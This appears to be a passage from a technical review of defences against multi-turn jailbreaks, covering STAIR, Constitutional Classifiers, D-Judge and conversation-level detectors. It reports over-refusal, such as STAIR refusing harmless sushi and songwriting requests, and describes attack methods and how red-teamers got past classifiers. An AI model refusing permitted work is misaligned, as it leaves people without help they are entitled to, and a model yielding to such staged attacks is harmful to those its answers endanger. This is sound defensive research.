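STAIR addresses shallow refusals by training the model to work through a request in titled steps before giving its final answer. The model therefore doesn't have to decide whether to refuse in its first few words.

Reasoning alone did not make Llama-3.1-8B safer. When Zhang and colleagues simply told the model to think step by step, its jailbreak score went from 0.41 to 0.38. They therefore trained it in stages. GPT-4o first rewrote 20,000 example replies as structured reasoning, and the model learned to imitate them. It then generated several possible next steps at each point of its own reasoning, followed them to a final answer, and rated that answer for helpfulness, *H*, and safety, *S*, each from −1 to 1. The two ratings combine into a reward:

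*R* = *S* · *H* + 2*S*

Safe answers always get a positive reward, from 1 for a useless answer to 3 for a helpful one. Unsafe answers always get a negative reward, as low as −3 when they give detailed help. The rewards for the final answers are passed back to the steps that led to them. DPO then makes the better steps more likely, and the process repeats for three rounds.

The jailbreak score rose to 0.65 after the imitation stage, then to 0.70, 0.80 and 0.88 over the three rounds. The two larger increases came in the rounds that included jailbreak prompts, so familiarity with such prompts may account for some of the gain. Repetition also mattered, since a version that used all the prompts in a single round reached only 0.73.

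STAIR, unlike the other two methods, was trained without staged attacks. Attacks still succeeded least often against it, at an average of 31.4%, which might suggest that careful reasoning carries over from single messages to conversations. But the model fully answered only 53.1% of harmless prompts, so much of this protection may come from a general tendency to refuse.

The results reported by STAIR's developers gave little sign of this problem. On a test of everyday instructions, the share of answers that a judge preferred to GPT-4's rose from 25.6% to 38.7%. On XSTest, they reported only how often the model refused harmful prompts. When Miah and colleagues tested the harmless prompts, STAIR fully answered 62.0% of them, compared with 92.8% for the undefended model. A model can therefore become more helpful with ordinary questions and still refuse far too many harmless ones that sound dangerous.

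When Miah and colleagues read STAIR's reasoning, they found that its opening analysis largely determined whether it refused. STAIR refused the question "where can I score decent sushi for free?" as a policy violation and declined to help a composer with the theme for an erotic film, but it complied with harmful requests in an academic setting. In attacks, its reasoning averaged 224 tokens before a refusal and 825 when it allowed the request. The shorter reasoning is consistent with a quick judgement based on wording, although some refusals are easy and need little thought. Miah and colleagues built a competing method and chose the examples, but the results on harmless prompts are consistent with their finding.

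### Does the model learn intent or the attacks?

Red-Queen-Guard offers the clearest evidence that a model can learn to refuse the attacks in its training data without learning to recognise harmful intent in general. The Red Queen attack succeeded less than 1% of the time against it, but the seven attacks in the comparison succeeded between 9.2% and 80.0% of the time. Some of this gap is unrelated to the training, because the settings also differ in the judge and the number of attempts, among other things. The gap between ActorAttack and ICON is harder to attribute to such differences, because both were tested against the same defended model.

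X-Guard cut the success rate of X-Teaming, an attack from its own developers, by 36%, less than it achieved against four of the other six attacks. This suggests that it did not mainly learn to recognise its developers' own attacks. Red-Queen-Guard, which came from a different project, cut X-Teaming's success rate by 66%. Preference training may be more effective than imitation because it also shows the model what to avoid, but the two datasets differ too much to tell.

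So some of the learning transfers, and internal measurements by Husieva and Alvarez may explain why it transfers unevenly. A harmfulness direction from one attack detected harmful conversations from another with some success, but the directions were only loosely similar. X-Teaming's direction had particularly little in common with those of Crescendo and ActorAttack. Training on one style of attack may therefore strengthen the model's response to some conversations and barely affect its response to others.

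ICON was difficult for all three methods to defend against. Its conversations are short and depend more on an authoritative setting than on a long escalation, so a model trained to distrust gradual escalation may fail to refuse them. STAIR's vulnerability to academic settings would also help such an attack. A model that reliably tracked the user's purpose should be less affected by the setting.

General caution can also look like transfer, because a model that becomes more likely to refuse anything sensitive will stop some unfamiliar attacks. The single harmless prompts in the comparison can't distinguish this caution from an ability to follow intent. Researchers could test for the difference with pairs of conversations that share the same early turns but end in either a harmful or a harmless request. They could add innocent conversations that narrow from a broad subject to a specific detail,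 as a student's questions often do. A model that follows intent should answer the harmless final request in both cases.

### Why the gains cost helpfulness

From X-Guard to Red-Queen-Guard to STAIR, each further reduction in attack success was smaller and came with a larger drop in full answers to harmless prompts. Compared with the undefended model, X-Guard lowered the average attack success rate by 30.5 percentage points and the share of harmless prompts fully answered by 5.5. Compared with X-Guard, Red-Queen-Guard lowered the attack rate by another 6.9 points and the share of full answers by another 8.7. Compared with Red-Queen-Guard, STAIR lowered the attack rate by another 6.1 points and the share of full answers by another 25.7.

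The training data can explain part of this. If every training conversation about tomorrow's quiz ends in a refusal, the chatbot can learn to refuse whenever someone mentions the quiz, because the subject predicts the correct reply as well as the contestant's purpose does. General examples that never mention the quiz, such as those about recipes or programming, would not correct this. The chatbot needs training conversations in which someone asks about the quiz's prize money or starting time and gets an answer.

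X-Guard's general examples probably helped preserve most of its helpfulness, but neither X-Guard nor Red-Queen-Guard dedicates part of its training data to harmless conversations on sensitive subjects. TRACE does, and its results show that successful attacks can fall sharply without an increase in refusals of harmless prompts.

STAIR's reward may add to the problem. Take a question where a full answer would earn 3 if it turned out to be safe and −3 if it turned out to be unsafe. With a probability *p* that it is unsafe, its expected reward is

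3(1 − *p*) − 3*p* = 3 − 6*p*

A useless but safe refusal earns 1, so refusing is the better choice once *p* exceeds one third. If the refusal is rated neutral (0) for helpfulness, it earns 2, and the threshold falls to one sixth. Actual ratings are rarely so extreme, and this calculation doesn't prove that the reward caused STAIR's refusals. But STAIR's reward still gives a needless refusal a modest positive score, whereas TRACE's training penalises it as heavily as a harmful answer.

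## Constitutional Classifiers and D-Judge: checking or changing the answer

Input classifiers, intent detection and trained refusals depend on recognising what the user wants. An output check examines the model's answer instead, so a disguised request is less likely to get past it.

For the quiz chatbot, such a check would only have to recognise tomorrow's answer, no matter which questions led to it. But it can miss an answer given away in pieces (see the first section) or a reply that is harmful only in light of the question, such as "Yes" when the contestant guesses the right name. A check that examines each reply together with the latest question could catch the "Yes" but would probably miss the scattered hints, so catching both requires examining the whole conversation.

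### Keyword checks and self-review

The simplest output check is a list of forbidden words. The quiz operator could search every reply for the name of tomorrow's answer, which takes almost no computation and adds no noticeable delay. But the search would miss a nickname or a description, and it would block an innocent reply about history that mentioned the same name. Keyword checks suit secrets with a fixed form, such as a password, but most harmful content can be worded in many ways.

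Another option is to ask the model to review its own answer before the user gets it. In a staged conversation, it is hard to decide whether the review should include the earlier turns. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the model's internal representation of a harmful answer looked more harmless when the earlier turns came before it, so a review within the same conversation may repeat the original mistake. Reviewing the answer alone avoids that influence, but the model then can't interpret an answer like "Yes", whose meaning depends on the earlier turns.

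Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested something close to self-review by instructing Claude 3.5 Sonnet to classify the inputs and outputs of the October 2024 release of the same model. One version had only the instructions, a second reasoned in writing first, and a third also had 32 examples. Classifiers the team trained from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, blocked more jailbreaks than any of these versions, caused fewer additional refusals and used less compute. Training for the task therefore mattered more than model size, at least for the chemical-weapons questions in this test.

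### Training data from written rules

The "constitution" in the name is a list of plain-language rules for what the classifiers should block and allow. For chemical weapons, the harmful categories include acquiring restricted chemicals, while the harmless ones include school chemistry and common medications. A language model without refusal training then writes questions and answers for every category. Further steps translate and paraphrase these examples or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. Sharma and colleagues also had a model generate new attacks, some with several turns.

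Developers can therefore cover a new danger by changing the rules and generating new training data, without waiting for people to collect examples. The harmless categories help keep the classifiers from blocking a whole subject, a problem the previous section described for refusal training.

The original system has two classifiers. The input classifier examines the user's side, and part of its job is to block attempts to agree on a code, because the output classifier examines only the reply and could not decode it. The output classifier computes a score after every token, so that it can stop a reply midway. If *z*ₜ is its raw score after *t* tokens, the estimated probability that the full reply will be harmful is

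*p*ₜ = σ(*z*ₜ)

where σ again turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. During training, Sharma and colleagues gradually replaced this with the highest value so far:

*p*ₜ = max(σ(*z*₁), …, σ(*z*ₜ))

This matches how the system works in use, because a stopped reply does not resume even if the next sentence would have been harmless.

A check of this kind can correctly flag a reply but stop it only after harmful text has appeared. In a test on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, the system blocked 96.7%. In 117 cases, or 1.17% of all attempts, the text before the cutoff already contained harmful material. The risk from a single answer is small, but a user could collect harmful text across the many answers in a staged conversation.

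### What the red-teamers achieved

To test a prototype, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people through HackerOne, a platform that pays for reports of security flaws. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. They tried to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that works on nearly all questions in a field. Participants' methods included escalating gradually over several turns and splitting a task into harmless-looking parts.

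None of the 113 reports contained all ten answers with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Nine had more than six answers that detailed. The headline results combine all methods, so they don't include a separate success rate for staged conversations.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for deployment. An improved version reduced the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It increased refusals in a sample of 5,000 real conversations by only 0.38 percentage points, and increased the compute needed to run the chatbot by 23.7%. But this version covered only chemical weapons. When the team applied the improved method to the prototype's broader set of rules, the false-positive rate on real traffic was about 1.74%.

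The team also replayed a sample of the red-teamers' prompts with different layers switched on. The attack success rate was 14% with the model's trained refusals alone, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers, so the output classifier stopped about three quarters of the attacks that the input classifier missed.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a guarded model to the public for a week. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get it to answer eight questions. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic argues that attacking the demo was easier than a real attack would be, because an automated grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough and because the company didn't update the classifiers during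 the week.

Counting only universal jailbreaks needs a justification, since a partial one can also do harm. Sharma and colleagues offer a simple model of a process with many steps, all of which have to succeed. They assume a 95% chance of success per step with detailed help and 50% with partial help. With the safeguards in place, an attacker gets detailed help 60% of the time and partial help otherwise, so the chance per step is

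0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

Over ten steps, the chance of finishing is about 60% without the safeguards and 7% with them. For a single step, it falls only from 95% to 77%, so the argument has little bearing on harms that need just one or two facts. The model also treats the steps as independent, although Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people can recover from a bad answer by asking again. This limits how well the argument applies to staged conversations, which consist of follow-up questions.

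### Judging the answer together with the conversation

Later red-teaming revealed a weakness in checking the request and the answer separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers could scatter a request through harmless text or obtain an answer that made sense only alongside the request. These disguises also made the model less useful to the attacker. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally but 32.3% and 49% under two of these attacks. An imperfect output check can therefore lower the quality of the answers that get through, although the gap between the two attacks suggests that some disguises reduce it much less than others.

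Anthropic replaced the pair with an *exchange classifier*. It first examines the user's input alone, then examines the reply in small batches as the model writes it, each time in the context of the conversation. Catching the quiz chatbot's "Yes" requires that context. The existing input classifier could evaluate replies this way without special training, but the new system used about 50% more compute than the old pair because a larger model now evaluated the replies.

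To reduce compute, Cunningham and colleagues first screen every exchange with a smaller classifier, which passes about a tenth of them to the larger one. If running the larger classifier on everything takes 1 unit of compute, the first screening takes 0.33 units and the second check about 0.10. As in the two-step arrangement for Llama Guard, a false alarm at the first stage leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

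The final version replaces the smaller classifier with a probe on the chatbot's own internal representations, which the model computes anyway. The probe raises a training problem that is familiar from staged conversations. Suppose two exchanges begin identically and only one turns harmful. The training label applies to the whole exchange, so ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 for the shared opening, even though the opening is harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the error at each token by

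*w*ₜ = exp(*z̄*ₜ) / Σₛ exp(*z̄*ₛ)

where *z̄*ₜ is the average raw score over the last 16 tokens. A passage with an average of 2 counts about 400 times as much as one with −4. The probe can rate a harmless opening as harmless with almost no penalty, whatever comes later, while a confident false alarm is heavily penalised.

If the probe's score is high enough, a larger classifier also examines the exchange, and the system combines both scores. In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 5.5% of exchanges went to the larger classifier.

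| System | Compute, relative to the old pair | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Smaller, then larger exchange classifier | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

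A serious weakness here is an attack that obtained answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The exchange classifier had fewer than half as many serious weaknesses per attempt as the old pair, but this is weak evidence because it had only two in total. If the two systems were equally robust, chance would produce a difference at least this favourable about a quarter of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 serious weaknesses in 993,000 attempts, against 13 in 695,000 for the old pair, which is more convincing. Some of that difference may come from newer underlying models and changes to the questions and rewards between tests.

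No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two exchange classifiers, using automated tools and considerable effort.

Compute overhead fell much more than the refusal rate, and its fall is less open to doubt. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the earlier system. It also reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from the 0.38% given in the 2025 paper to 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the old pair of classifiers and measured a refusal rate of 0.073%, which makes the drop to 0.050% about a third. The two intermediate systems refused slightly less often than the final one.

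The final system refuses 0.05% of exchanges, or one in 2,000, which meets the target worked out earlier for per-message classifiers. Scientists will probably be refused more often, because the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did. The rules cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the figures don't apply to a staged conversation about fraud or self-harm.

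### From refusal to fallback

Anthropic has since extended its classifiers to other subjects and changed what happens after a flag. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the checks for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 run on every request and cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, not only the latest message. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that when a biology classifier flags a request to the more capable Fable 5, the request goes instead to Opus 5, which is less able to help a malicious user.

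The fallback makes a false alarm less disruptive, so Anthropic can tolerate many more of them. It tells users of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 to expect high fallback rates for cybersecurity work and does not recommend these models for professional biology research. When the switch of models is visible, a user in a staged conversation can also see which turn set off the classifier.

Developers can distinguish these interventions from trained refusals. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* says that both appear in the software as a refusal, but that a separate field names the classifier responsible. Researchers testing the whole system could use that field to report which layer stopped an attack.

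### D-Judge: misleading an automated attacker

All the checks so far try to recognise harmful content. *D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) instead rewrites the chatbot's answers to disrupt the software running an automated attack.

In such an attack, one language model writes the user's messages. After each reply, a second model, the judge, scores how close the reply comes to the harmful goal, and the attacking software uses the score to revise the next message. Typically, it moves on to the next turn only if the new score beats all earlier ones:

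*s*ᵢ > max(*s*₁, …, *s*ᵢ₋₁)

It declares success when the score reaches the maximum.

D-Judge sits between the chatbot and the user and rewords each reply so that it seems more harmful than it is. Suppose an automated contestant gets the reply "It could be someone who worked in Paris", which the judge would score 2 out of 5. D-Judge might change it to "Here's the hint you wanted: someone who worked in Paris", which the judge might score 4. The contestant then builds on a line of questioning that has revealed very little. If the score is 5, it stops and wrongly reports success.

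To train the rewriter, a four-billion-parameter model, Gong and colleagues collected thousands of answers and generated up to ten rewordings of each. Llama Guard scored how unsafe each version seemed. They kept a rewording only if a separate model judged that it and the original each followed from the other. The rewriter first learned to imitate the versions that scored as more unsafe, then learned to prefer them through DPO, the preference training described in the previous section. In use, the same two-way comparison checks every rewrite, and the system tries up to five more times if the meaning has changed.

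The main tests used 159 harmful goals from HarmBench with GPT-4o as the chatbot. The table includes Qwen3Guard, the most effective conventional defence on average. Gong and colleagues tested the two single-turn attacks, PAIR and TAP, on a different set of goals and without the rival defences.

| Attack | Type | ASR without defence | ASR with Qwen3Guard | ASR with D-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | multi-turn | 81.8% | 54.7% | 12.0% |
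| Chain of Attack | multi-turn | 75.5% | 54.1% | 6.3% |
| ActorBreaker | multi-turn | 37.1% | 20.1% | 2.5% |
| FITD | multi-turn | 24.1% | 15.1% | 5.0% |
| X-Teaming | multi-turn | 73.0% | 58.0% | 17.0% |
| Multi-turn average | | 58.3% | 40.4% | 8.6% |
| PAIR | single-turn | 64.0% | not tested | 30.0% |
| TAP | single-turn | 80.2% | not tested | 36.0% |

D-Judge cut the average success rate of the multi-turn attacks by 85%, but cut the rates of the single-turn attacks PAIR and TAP by only a little over half. This may be because a false score early in a conversation can mislead the attacker in every later turn, which can't happen in a single-turn attack. The different goals and scoring scale may also account for some of the gap.

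The protection also depends on the attacker's judge. In a separate test with a four-point scale, D-Judge reduced X-Teaming's success rate from 51.6% to 6.4% when GPT-4o was the judge, but only from 65.2% to 34.8% when GPT-5.4 was. Telling the judge that replies might be reworded made almost no difference. When the attack software kept going after a maximum score, the success rate rose from 17.0% to 30.8%, so some of the benefit came from attacks stopping too soon.

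D-Judge combines well with defences that act on the model itself. On Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers alone lowered the average attack success rate from 45.6% to 17.0%, and D-Judge alone lowered it to 10.7%. Using both lowered it to 3.0%.

Ordinary users get reworded answers as well. On a general test of conversation, the average score fell from 8.99 to 8.34 out of 10, with larger losses in writing and the humanities. A language model gave these scores, and D-Judge is designed to distort such judgements, so the true loss is uncertain. Results hardly changed on a test of whether answers follow precise instructions, which doesn't rely on a language model as judge.

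More worryingly, the rewriter is instructed to remove warnings and words such as "might", which can matter a great deal in an answer about medication. The meaning check should reject such changes, but human reviewers found that about one in ten of the rewrites it accepted gave more or less usable information than the original.

Rewriting also takes time. At the speed Gong and colleagues report, rewriting a 300-token answer once takes about 1.6 seconds, or 2.4 seconds with the average number of attempts in ordinary conversations. Because the meaning check needs the complete text, users also lose the ability to read the answer as the model writes it, which the Constitutional Classifiers were designed to preserve.

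### Would it hinder a person?

D-Judge probably does little to stop a person, who can read the reply and tell that "someone who worked in Paris" is still only a hint. It deliberately leaves the content intact, so if the chatbot gives a harmful answer, the person gets it.

The way Gong and colleagues count successes makes this easy to overlook. They judge the chatbot's original answer when the attack ends. If a false score makes the software stop early, the attack counts as a failure, even though the chatbot hasn't refused anything and a person might have asked the next question. The 8.6% therefore measures how often a misled program succeeds, not how often the chatbot would give in to someone who kept going. They did not test human attackers.

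D-Judge could still hinder people who rely on an automated judge, or who lack the knowledge to tell a useful answer from a useless one. Anthropic thinks its grader made the public demo easier, which suggests that reliable feedback helps human attackers too. But an attacker can get that feedback elsewhere. Gong and colleagues expect D-Judge to fail against messages already perfected on another model, because the attacker no longer needs to learn from the replies.

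## Detectors that read the whole conversation

An operator can also add a separate detector that reads the conversation history. Its design depends on what makes staged conversations succeed, and researchers disagree about that.

### Staging, or just more attempts?

Every message in a long conversation gives the model another chance to make a mistake. Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn jailbreaks are simpler than they seem*, argue that this explains most of the success of multi-turn attacks. As Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, summarises their finding, such attacks are roughly equivalent to repeating a single-message attack, and the success rate after *k* attempts follows the curve

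*S*(*k*) = *A* − *B* · e^(−*ck*)

*A* is the ceiling that the success rate approaches, *B* is how far below that ceiling it starts, and *c* sets how fast the curve rises.

In the simplest case, every attempt succeeds with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is then 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, which is the same curve with *A* = *B* = 1 and *c* = −ln(1 − *p*). If *p* is 5%, at least one of ten attempts succeeds about 40% of the time. The model is no more likely to comply at the tenth attempt than at the first, though an observer might conclude that the attacker had worn it down.

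The maximum success rate is lower if some goals can never be achieved. Suppose attempts succeed 10% of the time on half of the goals and never on the rest. The average success rate for a first attempt is still 5%, but ten attempts achieve only about 33% of the goals, and no number of attempts achieves more than half.

Some results from Miah and colleagues fit this view. Within ten attempts, the single-message attack AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded against the undefended Llama-3.1-8B as often as X-Teaming did with up to three conversations of seven turns each. Against TRACE, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded 11.7% of the time within three attempts, which implies a chance of about 4% per attempt if attempts are independent. That would give 19% within five attempts and 34% within ten, close to the actual rates of 21.7% and 38.3%.

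This doesn't rule out an effect of staging, because the two attacks use differently written messages and their success rates come from different tests. The curve is also weak evidence, because many processes that level off would fit it, including gradual persuasion by a staged attack.

In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, conversations succeeded more often than single adversarial prompts with the same harmful goals, and the success rate rose with the number of turns. These results don't isolate the effect of staging, because each conversation gave the attacker several chances to succeed and each single prompt gave only one. If six independent messages each had a 5% chance of success, at least one would succeed 26% of the time without any staging. *MT-JailBench* (2026) also warns that a higher attack success rate may reflect a larger search budget. A fairer test would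 compare a six-turn conversation with six separate one-message conversations.

The two views call for different detectors. If repetition explains most successes, a detector should look for a goal that keeps coming back. It doesn't need to follow the direction of the conversation, as long as the attempts contain some sign of the goal. If staging has an effect of its own, individual messages may contain no sign of the goal, and the detector has to infer the direction from the messages and replies together. For example, a quiz contestant who asks for tomorrow's answer in ten different ways is repeating an attempt, while one who asks for the century and then the country is staging. An attacker can do both in one conversation.

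### Peak + Accumulation: scoring persistence without a language model

Corll follows the first view and concludes that persistence is the main signal. His detector runs in a proxy, software that sits between an application and the chatbot and inspects every request. Calling another language model would add 100 to 500 milliseconds per request, so he uses fixed text patterns. Each category of pattern has a weight, such as 0.5 for attempts to change the chatbot's role and 0.3 for claims of authority. A message's score is the sum of the weights of the categories it matches, capped at 1.

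The obvious way to combine these scores is to average them, perhaps with more weight on recent messages. But an average can't exceed the highest score in it. If every message scores 0.5, the average is 0.5 no matter how long the user persists, and a threshold of 0.7 never triggers. Corll's formula instead starts from the highest score and adds to it:

score = peak + 0.45 · *m* + 0.15 · (*d* − 1)

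Here *m* is the share of user messages that match any pattern, and *d* is the number of different categories matched. If no message matches, the score is zero. The formula adds 0.2 if the scores rise over at least three consecutive turns and 0.7 if the user keeps sending nearly identical messages. It caps the total at 1, and the proxy blocks the request at 0.7 or above.

If four messages score 0, 0.3, 0 and 0.5, and the two matches are in different categories, the conversation scores 0.875. The peak contributes 0.5, the share of messages that match (half) adds 0.225, and the one additional category adds 0.15. The table compares this with an average that gives the last message twice the weight of the first.

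| Scores of four messages | Categories | Weighted average | Peak + Accumulation | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0.3 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.41 | Allow |
| 0, 0.3, 0, 0.5 | 2 | 0.23 | 0.88 | Block |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.95 | Block |

The formula doesn't accumulate risk with length, despite its name. Four matches in four messages score the same as twenty in twenty, because *m* is a share rather than a count. This protects long harmless conversations from being flagged for their length, but harmless messages also dilute the signal. Corll attributes 15 of the detector's 54 missed attacks to harmless opening turns.

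The detector caught 534 of 588 attacks (90.8%) and wrongly flagged 121 of 10,066 harmless conversations (1.2%). Almost all the harmless conversations were real, but the attacks were artificial. Corll extracted suspicious sentences from a collection of jailbreak prompts, sorted them into the detector's own categories and assembled nearly all the attacks from them. The detection rate therefore mostly shows that the formula combines matches sensibly once the detector has found them.

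The tuning results also show how artificial the attacks were. Raising the persistence factor from 0.375 to 0.40 increased the detection rate from 77.4% to 89.8%, because in many of the attacks every message scored 0.3. With the higher factor, such a conversation gets 0.3 + 0.40 = 0.70, exactly the threshold. Corll describes the final test data as separate from the tuning data, but his plot of the tuning results gives the same numbers of attacks and harmless conversations as the final test, so the two sets may have overlapped.

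The detector caught none of the attacks in two datasets that use innocuous language, including one of gradual escalation. Corll excludes both datasets from his results as outside the method's scope, which is reasonable for a filter that matches phrases. An attacker who narrows down the answer with friendly questions, like the quiz contestant, would score zero at every turn. Peak + Accumulation takes little compute and catches persistent use of known phrases, but it offers almost no protection against staging in the stricter sense.

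### THRD: a running risk score

THRD, the history-based system by Ma and colleagues, evaluates meaning instead of matching phrases. It requires no training and works through prompts to a language model. At each turn, it combines three assessments:

- a rating of the current message, *R*, from 1 to 5;
- a judgement of whether the conversation history shows malicious intent;
- a judgement of whether the chatbot's previous reply may help the user towards something harmful.

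The second and third come from the previous turn. The reply assessment runs only under certain conditions and only after the user has received the reply, so it can't stop that reply but can make the system stricter at the next turn. A decision module then computes the risk score:

*F* = *R* + (1 − (*R* − 1)/4) · √(α*h*² + β*r*²)

The value *h* is a constant γ if the system judged the history malicious and zero otherwise. The value *r* works the same way for the reply, and α and β set the weights of *h* and *r*. The factor in front of the root shrinks from 1 to 0 as *R* rises from 1 to 5, so the history matters most when the current message looks harmless. THRD answers normally up to a score of 2.0, answers with safety constraints up to 3.5, and refuses above that.

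The next table shows the scores for α = β = 1 and γ = 1.5, which are invented values.

| Rating of current message | No earlier warning | One warning | Both warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0: answer | 2.5: constrain | 3.1: constrain |
| 2 | 2.0: answer | 3.1: constrain | 3.6: refuse |
| 3 | 3.0: constrain | 3.8: refuse | 4.1: refuse |
| 4 | 4.0: refuse | 4.4: refuse | 4.5: refuse |

Suppose the quiz contestant's fourth question scores only 2. It would get a normal answer on its own, but it gets a refusal if THRD has already flagged the history as suspicious and the last hint as too revealing.

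THRD cut the success rates of X-Teaming and Tempest on two small models from 73–100% without a defence to 0.2–4.0%. Refusals on XSTest rose by only 2.8 percentage points, to 12.4% on Qwen2.5-7B and 18.8% on Llama-3-8B.

Ma and colleagues removed parts of the system to measure what each contributed. On Llama-3-8B, X-Teaming succeeded on 86.7% of goals without a defence, 33.3% when the system rated only the current message, and 1.6% when the full system also used its two assessments of earlier turns. Rating messages one at a time therefore stopped well over half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

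Ma and colleagues also shuffled the conversation history before analysing it, to test whether the order of the turns matters. Tempest's success rate rose from 0.7% to 1.3% on one model and from 0.8% to 1.2% on the other. They take this as evidence that the system uses the order. But with 100 harmful goals, the increase is about half a goal, and nearly all of the protection remained. Tempest was also the easier attack to stop for defences that judge one message at a time, so the same experiment with X-Teaming would be a better test of whether order matters.

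The low refusal rate on XSTest's harmless prompts doesn't rule out false alarms about a conversation history, because XSTest uses only single prompts. THRD's penalty for rising risk particularly needs testing on long harmless conversations. The rule adds a penalty when the risk score has risen over three turns, but as written, it also applies when the score stays the same. A nurse whose questions all score 2 would therefore get the penalty from the third turn on and move from normal to constrained answers.

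A false alarm also affects the rest of the conversation, because once THRD refuses a message, it refuses every later one. Without this rule, X-Teaming's success rate rose from 1.6% to 5.2%, so the rule helps against attackers who rephrase a refused request. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may be too strict for a general-purpose chatbot and suggest that the system could let a conversation recover.

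On one consumer graphics card, the full assessment took about 15 seconds per turn with Qwen2.5-7B and 22 with Llama-3-8B, longer than most users would wait for every reply. The history analysis alone took 9.6 and 17.2 seconds, respectively.

### Defensive M2S: keeping only the user's messages

A detector that examines the whole conversation at every turn reprocesses the earlier messages each time. With 50-token questions and 300-token answers, a twenty-turn conversation contains 7,000 tokens, but the detector processes 73,500 in total (350 after the first turn, 700 after the second and so on) unless the software can reuse earlier computations. Examining only the user's messages would reduce the total to 10,500.

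In *Defensive M2S*, Kim (2026) trains guard models on shortened conversations. The method discards the chatbot's replies and lists the user's messages with hyphens, with numbers or as Python code. The guard model then labels the list as safe or unsafe. On SafeDialBench, a benchmark of staged conversations, the method reduced the average input for one guard model from 3,231 tokens to 173.

| Guard model | Detected: full conversation | Detected: hyphens | Detected: numbers | Detected: Python |
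|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 75.1% | 24.1% | 24.5% | 17.2% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | 99.0% | 67.6% | 87.8% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 54.9% | 93.8% | 33.6% | 30.6% |

Kim highlights Qwen3Guard's 93.8% detection rate, but eight of the nine combinations did worse than the same model with the full conversation. Qwen3Guard's rate fell to 33.6% when numbers replaced the hyphens, even though the messages were identical. A guard that had learned to recognise the user's purpose shouldn't be so sensitive to the format. With the full conversation, Qwen3Guard scored exactly 54.9% in all three training runs, whereas every other combination varied from run to run. A problem with this baseline may therefore explain part of the gap between 54.9% and 93.8%.

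Kim reports no false-alarm rate for this benchmark, so a guard that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The only false-alarm figures come from a smaller test of 102 attacks and 93 harmless conversations, where Llama Guard with the hyphen format detected 98.0% of attacks and wrongly flagged one harmless conversation. A list of user messages can evidently be enough to detect some attacks, but Llama Guard detected only 24.1% on the larger benchmark.

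The claimed reduction in training tokens also comes partly from how Kim sets up the comparison. Suppose every message and reply has 100 tokens. For a ten-turn conversation, Kim counts 21,000 tokens for ordinary training and 1,000 for the compressed version. Ordinary training uses 10,000 tokens to generate the chatbot's replies and 11,000 to train on every partial conversation, from the first turn alone to all ten, so that the guard can detect an attack at any stage. The compressed version trains only on the complete conversation. If it also trained on the partial ones, it would need 5,500 tokens, half of the 11,000 that ordinary training uses for this step. The reduction in input during use does not depend on this choice.

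Discarding the replies saves the most tokens because they are usually the longest part of a conversation. But it hides how much the chatbot has already disclosed. The quiz contestant's list of questions looks the same whether the chatbot answered them all or refused after the first. Kim acknowledges that the guard may miss signs that the chatbot has begun to comply.

### A detector that summarises each message

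*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector, developed at the security company Zscaler, that keeps the replies and saves computation in another way. An ordinary language model's attention mechanism compares every token with every other, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. The detector avoids this by working in two stages.

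An encoder with 278 million parameters processes each message or reply separately. It produces a summary in the form of a list of 768 numbers, and a similar list for each token. A second, smaller network then compares the summaries to find patterns across the conversation, and can go back to individual tokens when the summaries lack detail. It outputs a single probability that the conversation is an attack.

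The detector handles up to 24 messages and replies of 256 tokens each, for a total of 6,144 tokens. Processing them as one text would take about 37.7 million comparisons per layer (6,144²), while processing them separately takes about 1.6 million (24 × 256²). The second network adds roughly 150,000 per layer, mostly to look up individual tokens.

Hu and colleagues trained the detector on 98,626 conversations, about half of them attacks. They tested it on 14,038 others and compared it with several general models that had instructions for the task but no special training.

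| Detector | Attacks detected | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical detector | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| Same encoder, summaries averaged | 75.6% | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% |
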